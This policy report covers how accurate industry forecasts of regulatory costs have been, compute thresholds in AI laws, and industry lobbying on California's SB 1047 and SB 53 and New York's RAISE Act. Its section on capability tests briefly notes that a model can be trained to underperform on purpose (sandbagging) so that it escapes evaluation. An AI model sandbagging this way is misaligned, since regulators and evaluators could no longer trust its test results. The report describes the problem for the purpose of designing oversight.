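Britain's electricity board made its forecast in 1979, nine years before the European directive on power station emissions. It priced equipment for cleaning the smoke from coal, but after privatisation the industry switched heavily to gas and didn't need most of that equipment. The board could have priced the equipment correctly and still been wrong by a factor of five or more.

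The German case is more useful because the forecasts assumed much the same equipment that was eventually used. The power companies had little experience with it. The regulator asked the suppliers, who had already prepared many bids, and its estimates were 13% to 21% below the actual cost. The industry's estimates were too high, and by a larger margin. Suppliers also have an interest in the outcome, since a low estimate may help create a market for what they sell.

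Oosterhuis and colleagues believe that German companies inflated their figures partly to try to stop the law. Across their cases, though, they found "little evidence of industry knowingly providing biased cost estimates". An honest estimate can still be far too high. Firms facing an uncertain technology tend to assume the worst. They also have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply with a rule that may never pass, so an analyst may quote the price of equipment already on sale.

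Predictions that a regulation would ruin an industry have been less accurate than predictions of its cost. In the 1970s the president of Firestone's plastics division said that a proposed limit on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, put his industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". OSHA imposed the limit, and researchers at the Wharton School later estimated the cost at about $20 million a year. The price of the plastic made from the gas rose by about 6%. *Cry Wolf* (2015), a report by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, cites a warning that EU limits on such substances in electronics would do "irreparable damage" to the industry in Europe. It puts the initial cost at 1.9% of annual turnover and later costs at 0.4%. Those costs may have hurt firms with thin margins, but they were far from ruinous for the industry.

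Job losses are harder to check. A 1990 study for the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, predicted that amendments to the Clean Air Act would eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, mostly at coke ovens. Almost seven years later, fewer than 7,000 workers had received help from the fund for those who lost their jobs because of the law, and none of them came from closed coke plants. Some displaced workers may never have applied, but coke and blast furnace production had also grown.

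### What an average can hide

Simpson (2011) explains in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost is a misleading way to measure exaggeration. Suppose an agency forecasts $100 million for each of two rules, and one costs $50 million and the other $200 million. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 looks like a 25% overestimate. But the agency forecast $200 million in total, and the rules cost $250 million. The average is misleading because the ratio can rise without limit when a rule costs less than forecast but can't fall below zero when a rule costs more.

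Counting how often forecasts are too high has a similar flaw. If four rules out of five cost $50 million and the fifth costs $300 million, the average is $100 million. An agency that forecast $100 million every time would be right on average and too high in 80% of cases. Simpson gives reasons to expect costs to be lopsided like this. For example, the total is often the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, and occasionally both are large.

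Simpson proposed a regression instead, which tests whether forecasts and outcomes match apart from random error. With 18 rules from four countries, he could not reject the hypothesis that regulators' forecasts were unbiased. The sample was small and included only one EPA rule, and *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), the journal version, warns against treating this as strong evidence of no bias. Simpson was more struck by how inaccurate the forecasts were, with ratios of forecast to outcome ranging from 0.2 to 11.

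His test left out industry's forecasts, which he expected to be inflated because firms have a strong incentive to overstate costs. The same arithmetic applies to them, but some rules would have had to cost far more than industry forecast to offset the overestimates in the table. If nine industry forecasts of $100 million each turned out to be double the real cost, a tenth rule, also forecast at $100 million, would have to cost $550 million for industry to have been right on average. A bigger weakness of the table is that its cases are not a random sample. Writers who want to show that industry exaggerates remember the worst forecasts, and forecasts that were about right are less interesting to write about.

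*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), by EPA and outside economists, examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. It found that firms complied with ten of the rules in ways the agency had not expected. In one typical case, the EPA expected most car plants to install expensive equipment to capture paint fumes, but carmakers worked with their suppliers to reformulate the paint, sometimes across a whole company at once.

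The studies gave an indication of total cost for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and was about right on the early years of the third. Its estimates of unit costs were probably too high for four rules and too low for two, at least for some of the firms affected. Fraas and colleagues drew no general conclusion about the direction of error.

Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) quotes the EPA's explanation that its models cannot anticipate every method power companies may invent. It adds that costs are sometimes higher than expected, for instance when supply chains fail.

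### When costs exceeded the forecast

In 1988 the EPA forecast the cost of banning aldicarb, a pesticide, and correctly predicted what farmers would use instead. But the substitutes worked much less well on potatoes than the agency had assumed, so a potato grower who had testified that they were poor would have been right. A virus spread, and the lost potato harvests alone may have cost over $100 million. The EPA had forecast a cost of $135 million for all crops. It later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

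Carmakers probably forecast the cost of the brake light in or near the rear window of US cars more accurately than the regulator did. *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the regulator's highest estimate as $7.07 per car and the industry's as $17. Harrington and colleagues note that the light cost about double the regulator's forecast. If they mean the same forecast, the light actually cost up to about $14 per car.

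Truck dealers say that the EPA made a larger error on its emissions rules for 2004 to 2010. According to NADA, the US car dealers' association, the agency underestimated compliance costs by a factor of two to five. Truckinginfo's *ATD Study EPA Grossly Underestimated Emissions Systems Costs* reports that prices rose by more than $21,000 per truck, compared with a forecast of $5,000. The dealers were fighting new fuel economy rules when they published the study, and invoice surcharges show what manufacturers charged, which may be more than they spent. Still, the invoices document real charges, including a Peterbilt surcharge of over $9,200 for the 2010 rules alone.

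The EPA also expected its 2010 renewable fuel rule to save money, partly because it thought refiners could soon make large amounts of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste. That technology never reached the necessary scale, and Fraas and colleagues judge that the agency probably underestimated the cost. Forecasts that count on innovation can therefore be as inaccurate as those that ignore it.

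Cleanup and public works projects often run far over budget. The EPA estimated in 1972 that the country needed to spend $12.6 billion on sewage treatment, and actual spending by 1981 exceeded $160 billion. Harrington and colleagues suggest that these forecasts differ from forecasts of regulatory cost because of who gains from them. An agency and its contractors want a project to go ahead, so a high estimate doesn't help them, but it does help a regulated firm, which usually wants the rule to fail.

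### How large a discount the record supports

Halving a firm's own forecast of what a rule will cost is a reasonable first adjustment. The German power companies' estimate was about 1.6 times the actual cost or a little more, and most of the other industry forecasts were more than double the actual cost. The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to support a more exact number. Nearly all concern pollution or workplace hazards, so applying the discount to forecasts about AI bills is a guess by analogy.

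The kind of claim matters more than the exact fraction:

- **Flexible rules with time to comply.** The discount should be largest here, because firms can look for a cheaper method than the one they priced.
- **Equipment that firms can already buy.** A smaller discount is enough when the rule prescribes the equipment, and a supplier's quotation gives the committee something to check the firm's figure against.
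- **Technology that does not yet work.** The record gives no reason to mark these forecasts down, and the real cost may be higher.
- **Predictions of ruin or mass job losses.** These deserve little weight unless the witness supplies figures and the assumptions behind them.
- **An agency's forecast.** It needs a wide margin of error in both directions. Cutting it automatically would be a mistake, especially for unit costs.

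Suppose a safety rule would save the public $5 million and a firm says that complying would cost $4 million. The rule is worth having at that cost or at half of it, so the committee has little reason to dispute the estimate. If the firm says $8 million, the rule is not worth having at that cost but would be at half of it. The committee then needs to know which method of compliance the firm priced and whether it looked for a cheaper one. It also needs to know why the real cost might be lower, because if the reason is that many firms would ignore the rule, the $5 million benefit would shrink too.

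## How compute thresholds work and the arguments about them

The total cost of a rule depends on how many firms have to follow it. Several AI laws use a compute threshold to determine whom they cover, with legal duties beginning when training a model takes more than a set number of operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26. Companies and their allies tell lawmakers that such thresholds are crude, go out of date and miss the real risks. Independent researchers make many of the same criticisms, so those criticisms deserve an answer even when they come from industry.

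### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns by predicting the next one. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

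6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single elementary arithmetic step. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^25. The model would cross that threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and at 20 trillion it would reach 1.2 × 10^25.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this formula against a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the detailed calculation's 4.06 × 10^25.

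A second method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the training time. If the company in the example used 5,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed, the smaller run would take 52 days and the larger one 69.

The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, but that difference can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they suggest that developers report both figures and regulators use the geometric mean. If the hardware method put the smaller run at 1.26 × 10^25, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, and the law would cover a model that would be exempt under the formula alone.

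Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes its V4 Pro model as having 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and more than 32 trillion training tokens. At 32 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. Counting every parameter would give 3.1 × 10^26, well above both thresholds.

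That estimate leaves out the training DeepSeek did afterwards, and another 7% would put V4 Pro over the threshold. EU law counts this later training, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds* (an earlier paper with the same main title), recommend counting only the main training run. They argue that later adjustments usually add little compute and that many firms make them.

The choice can matter far more for other training methods. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, learned from games against itself. Searching for each move took about 540 times as much computation as training on the result. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because its results were useful only for training that system.

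### What a threshold is for

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, wrote an early defence of thresholds. They argue that a regulator needs an easy first filter to separate the few models worth examining from the rest. Compute works as that filter because a developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design.

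Training compute rises with a developer's spending, so a high enough threshold exempts small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler put the price of the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, and for 10^26 at about $70 million, not counting staff or experiments. A well-funded start-up can afford the lower figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, lists systems from two start-ups, Mistral and Inflection, at or above 10^25.

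The timing matters because some duties have to begin before the model is finished. A thief could steal a model during training, so a security rule triggered by tests on the finished model would take effect too late.

Heim and Koessler propose that developers who exceed a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. They argue that most safety measures should then depend on the results, not on the amount of compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and warns against using compute to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable.

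### What developers know

A legislator choosing the number is at a disadvantage, because developers know several things that outsiders mostly have to guess:

- Which training runs they are planning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer plans the infrastructure 3 to 12 months before a run and commits the chips in the last two weeks. Outsiders may not hear of the model until its release.
- What their models can do. The developer sees all of its own test results and chooses which to publish.
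- What compliance would really cost, including how much of the required testing they already do for their own purposes.
- How easily they could restructure a run to stay below the line. The company in the example could stop at 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion and finish at 9.6 × 10^24. Only its engineers know how much performance that would sacrifice.

The simplest way to stay below a compute threshold is to train on fewer tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four others from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when people use it. The rules for counting compute can also leave gaps. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its blocks for each token. If a developer used several trained models as those blocks, Erben and colleagues would normally count only the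 compute of the largest block. They concede that a firm could hide some of its total compute this way.

V4 Pro's training compute is just under the European threshold. DeepSeek may have been trying to avoid crossing it, or may only have wanted a model that was cheap to train and run. An outsider can't tell which, because the compute figure would be the same in either case.

Most developers don't publish enough information to apply the formula. Epoch AI rated its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list. For some of the others, it estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also names 22 models that are probably under 10^25 but might not be.

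A regulator can demand a developer's compute figures, but checking them is harder. Comparing the two methods of estimating compute would expose a careless error, but perhaps not a lie, because the developer supplies the inputs for both. Cloud companies hold independent records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some cloud companies also develop models.

### Compute as a measure of risk

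The main early critique, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data and training methods have let small models outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, occur in models far below either threshold. Hooker also points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

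Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer. Cohere later turned the essay into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, and makes Command R, one of the essay's examples of an efficient small model. That is a reason to check the examples, which anyone can do by comparing the models' scores. A fairer objection is that the examples compare models by parameter count. A small model may have been trained on many more tokens, so the gap in compute can be narrower than the gap in size.

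Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. Compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts what it can do, which predicts the risk, but each of these predictions is imprecise. They call compute a "very crude proxy" but think it is good enough to use as a filter.

Whether they are right depends on what happens to models above the line and which dangerous models fall below it. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and properly examining each one costs $2 million. Examining them all would cost $400 million. If a compute line picks out 20 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, the cost falls to $40 million, but two dangerous models go unexamined. That may be worthwhile if models above the line are only examined. If they were banned, the line would also keep 12 safe models off the market.

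The two models that fall below the threshold are a smaller problem if the regulator can reach them another way. EU law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had made the criteria for designating such models a lower priority for the year.

### Doing more with less compute

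Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 a year from now at the slowest rate, and less than 2 × 10^23 at the fastest.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can have a similar effect. The small model benefits from the larger one's training, but the accounting rules that Erben and colleagues propose don't count that training towards the small model's total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run, which take little compute, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, the 9 × 10^24 model in the example could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26.

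Developers can also let a model work for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it, although the gains can level off unless engineers find ways to use the extra compute. Counting this compute towards the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold law imposes a duty based on this compute, but it still describes training compute as a useful first screen.

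These criticisms are strongest against a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger. They are weaker against one meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, because the largest developers can use the same improvements in their own, bigger training runs. Erben and colleagues recommend thresholds only for the second purpose, aimed at the top 10 to 20 models.

Their version would fail if leading developers stopped enlarging their main training runs and relied instead on improvements that need little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but they were surprised that DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. Even if the filter keeps working, a dangerous ability will eventually reach models trained with too little compute for it to catch. Erben and colleagues would leave those models to other rules. *The Closing Window* would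 lower the threshold, but warns that compute rules would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Numbers that go out of date

Developers keep building larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how much compute the industry would have and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes.

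| | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimate | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% interval | 103–306 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 stops in mid-2025, so today's total is almost certainly higher. Two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26, but the list gives no compute figure for eight others. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The law would cover a somewhat different number, because some of these models are not sold in Europe and some firms may have to comply after modifying another company's model.

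More models mean more work for the regulator. The unit that evaluates models for the EU has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation takes four people three months, the unit can do 36 a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies an average of about 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP up to the end of 2028, with more in the later years, so the unit would fall behind even if its staff did nothing else.

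Erben and colleagues therefore advise raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make the same abilities possible with less compute. Both arguments are sound, so a firm can give a committee an honest reason to move the threshold in either direction. Legislators first have to decide whether they want to monitor the leading developers or catch every model with a particular dangerous ability.

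A threshold can also move automatically. Hooker suggests tying it to a percentile of the models released each year. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But developers could not be sure in advance where such a threshold would be, and a leading firm could shift it. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the firm then announced a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and the firm's next model, at 10^26, would be exempt from the duties.

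### Capability tests

Many critics would prefer the law to depend on what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, a think tank submission that cites Hooker, asked the US government for performance thresholds that change over time. A test of whether a model can help write a computer virus measures the risk more directly than a count of operations does.

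Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists. Results also vary with the wording of the questions, and a poor score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. Developers can train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging), and the version they submit may differ from the one they sell. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests should not be the main trigger because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

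Having outsiders run the tests reduces some of these problems, but someone still has to choose which models to test. Testing them all would cost $400 million in the earlier example. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as the first filter and capability as the second. This keeps the weakness of the compute filter but spends the testing budget on the models where tests are most likely to find something.

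*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute for now as an imperfect measure. It says that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, lose their value too quickly to give legal certainty, and it asks for a capability-based option alongside compute. If developers could choose which test applied to them, those with a large but weak model would choose capability, those with a small but dangerous model would choose compute, and both would escape the duties. A law that applied when a model met either test would avoid this.

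### Revenue and spending tests

A revenue test is simpler. Large companies already have audited accounts, so a regulator could see whom the law covers without knowing anything about AI, and small firms would be exempt. But revenue is a poor guide to what a firm can build. The law would miss a start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained one of the largest models in the world but sold nothing, while covering a supermarket chain that used a small model to manage its stock. Revenue therefore works better as an extra condition, to exempt small firms, than as the only test.

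A spending threshold would cover a well-funded new company. Erben and colleagues considered a threshold based on training cost and thought it feasible but no better than counting operations. Each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute as the year before, so a $7 million limit would allow about 4.5 times as much compute after five years.

It is also unclear which costs to count. heise online's *AI Model DeepSeek v4* puts the cost of training DeepSeek-R1 at less than $300,000, but that figure excludes the much more expensive base model on which DeepSeek built it. It is similarly unclear whether to count staff and failed experiments, which a firm near the limit would have a strong incentive to leave out.

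### Who gains from each design

The table lists what each group stands to gain or lose, as inferred from its commercial position rather than its statements to lawmakers. Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for others to download and modify.

| Group | Compute threshold | Capability test | Revenue or spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Covered, but can plan for it; rivals just above the line feel the cost more | Can shape the result if they run the tests themselves | Covered by either; lose if a revenue test exempts a rich rival |
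| Start-ups | Gain if they stay below the line | Efficient ones lose their exemption | Gain most from a revenue test; a spending test catches the well funded |
| Open-weight developers | Gain if their models are efficient; very large releases are covered | Lose if small models score well or others improve them after release | Gain from a revenue test, since free downloads bring in little |
| Chip makers | Lose if customers shrink their runs or governments track large chip purchases | Gain, because using more chips triggers nothing by itself | Lose from a spending test; a revenue test hardly affects them |
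| The public | Gets early notice, but misses dangerous models that used little compute | Gets the best measure of risk, but late and perhaps from the firm itself | Gets a rule that is cheap to enforce, but a revenue test misses newcomers |

Large developers may prefer a low compute threshold even though it covers them. If the duties cost $2 million per model, they add 29% to the chip bill for a training run of 10^25 FLOP but only 3% for one of 10^26. A leading firm could support a threshold of 10^25 because it takes the risks seriously, because the threshold burdens its challengers more, or both.

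Some companies belong in more than one row. Nvidia sells chips but has also trained a model, Nemotron-4 340B, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta is a large developer that also released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download. Before relying on such a company's view of a threshold, a committee would need to ask which part of the company's business the threshold affects most.

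## Industry submissions on the California and New York frontier AI laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Many of the industry letters and bill drafts are public, especially for California, so readers can compare what companies asked for with what legislators changed.

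### What SB 1047 required

The 3 July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

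Legislators had already revised the bill several times. Wiener had added the $100 million test to exclude start-ups, but other changes made the bill stricter. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed outside audits from 2028 and removed an exemption from some of the duties.

### What companies told legislators

Most of the large companies made broad predictions. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Meta objected more specifically to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to the burden on developers who release their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the trade association NetChoice called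 the harms theoretical and the damage to California's economy "all too real", although both were forecasts.

a16z (2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sent Wiener a detailed legal critique on 2 August. It held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it was well placed to know what start-ups spend. It said that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million. But its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, and a start-up can spread such a sum over several models. The bill's test applied to the computing cost of a single model.

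The July text also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. As a16z correctly pointed out, this threshold had no dollar minimum, but at the chip prices Heim and Koessler estimated, that much computing would cost about $21 million. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill's definition of a developer included only those who did the initial training or fine-tuned at or above the threshold.

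a16z then counted three existing models above the fine-tuning limit, but their makers had trained them from scratch. None was a fine-tuned version of a covered model, and according to Wiener no publicly released model was yet large enough to be covered.

The most repeated forecast was that developers would leave the state. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes OpenAI predicting that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to go elsewhere. Some people outside the industry were also worried, including Representative Zoe Lofgren, who warned in a letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

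Whether a company would benefit from leaving California depended on whether the bill covered developers based elsewhere. Wiener said it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. a16z replied that the text contained no such condition and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could avoid the law by moving. The firm was right that the July text did not mention doing business in the state. If a court had still applied the law to models sold there, as Wiener expected, a company could have avoided it only by giving up its Californian customers.

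### The claim that developers risked prison

Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter from founders against the California bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the letter's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The July text did create a criminal risk. Every year the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. According to the bill's summary, this expanded the crime of perjury.

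But under the California standard quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a person commits perjury only if they knew the statement was false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not meet that standard. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July, called the founders' claim "categorically false" on these grounds and added that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model are not perjury.

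In its reply, a16z accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. It argued that officers would still have to swear to judgments about the size of uncertain risks. They might be prosecuted for leaving out a dire but unlikely outcome, a16z argued, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative.

The prediction about lawyers is the stronger argument. Although the failed perjury investigation of the tobacco executives suggests that a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer did not believe her own estimate of a risk, a nervous officer might still pad the certificate. a16z also wrote that developers would have to certify before releasing their products, but the July text set the first deadline at 30 days after release.

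The founders' claim was therefore false as worded. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* had earlier given a more accurate summary, saying that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator. Legislators could check these claims without technical expertise by reading the bill and California's perjury law.

### Anthropic's amendments and the veto

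Anthropic (2024) wrote on 23 July that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected most to the state enforcing detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that companies should publish a protocol of their own design and tell the truth about it, and that a court should consider the protocol's quality if a catastrophe followed.

Part of this argument drew on experience that few outsiders had. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and applying it to a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. This experience is good evidence that a detailed standard would have been hard to write in 2024. It is weaker evidence that the state should not intervene until something goes wrong, since the company would benefit from that choice and the public would bear much of the risk.

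The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. The amendments removed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but moved some of its powers to another agency. They also replaced perjury with civil liability for false statements, and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard.

Brookings reports that under the amended bill, the Attorney General could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter on 21 August that the Attorney General could still seek court orders earlier. Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

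On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, preferring federal regulation. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener responds that the company had not criticised a single provision. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which some employees disagreed with their employers, calling it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Two leading developers and some of their staff reached different conclusions from similar technical knowledge, so a committee that heard from only one of them would have been misled about what the industry knew.

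Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His first objection implied that the bill covered too few developers, which was the opposite of a16z's complaint.

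### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations and relied mainly on disclosure. The bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the state would not set standards for those frameworks. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, notes that SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI. The bill therefore left out what Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal.

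In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 56 names in support, three of them versions of the same group, Encode. They included Anthropic, the University of California, labour unions, children's advocates and AI safety organisations. The nine opponents were all business or industry groups:

- **Opposed:** the Business Software Association, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.
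- **Opposed unless amended:** the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association.

The committee's analysis also lists 13 kinds of change legislators had made "to address opposition concerns" since the committee first passed the bill in July. They raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits. They took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and had companies summarize their assessments of risks from internally used models confidentially for the state instead of disclosing them publicly.

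Two of the provisions they weakened were recent additions. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had proposed the $100 million revenue test to spare smaller start-ups. It had also proposed requiring annual audits from 2030, but that requirement lasted less than two months.

Not every change favoured industry. The July bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September bill lowered that number to 50. Three of the trade groups had asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and were still asking in September.

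### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with stiffer terms than SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 allowed 15 days, or 24 hours when there was an imminent danger to life. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models.

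Hochul did not decide on the bill until December. In August, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million in commitments. In November, the PAC chose Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly and a candidate for Congress, as its first target.

Hochul asked for changes that would bring the bill closer to California's law. She signed the original text on the understanding that legislators would pass those changes in 2026, and they did. A large developer is now one with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California, although the law still uses 10^26 operations to define the models it covers. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, but the 72-hour deadline stayed.

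### Requests and results

The table compares the main changes. "Before" means the July 2024 text of SB 1047, the text of SB 53 after the committee's July 2025 amendments, and the RAISE Act text passed in June 2025.

| Provision | Before | Request | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: penalties before any harm | Available for any violation | Anthropic: only for missing or false protocols, or imminent catastrophe | Only once harm is imminent or has occurred |
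| SB 1047: Frontier Model Division | New regulator | Anthropic: abolish it | Abolished; some powers moved |
| SB 1047: false certification | Perjury | Anthropic: remove perjury; a16z: reconsider it | Civil liability |
| SB 1047: fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 operations | Anthropic: $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million |
| SB 1047: incident reports | 72 hours | Anthropic: 15 days | Not relaxed; SB 53 later allowed 15 days |
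| SB 53: revenue test | $100 million | Trade groups: judge the model's risk, not the developer's size | $500 million |
| SB 53: independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | a16z had objected to audits in SB 1047 | Dropped |
| SB 53: changing who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | a16z had objected to a similar power in SB 1047 | State technology department advises; legislature decides |
| SB 53: maximum penalty | $10 million | Trade groups: make it proportionate | $1 million |
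| RAISE Act: large developer | $100 million spent on compute | Hochul: move closer to California's law | $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act: maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | Hochul: move closer to California's law | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Whether industry caused the changes

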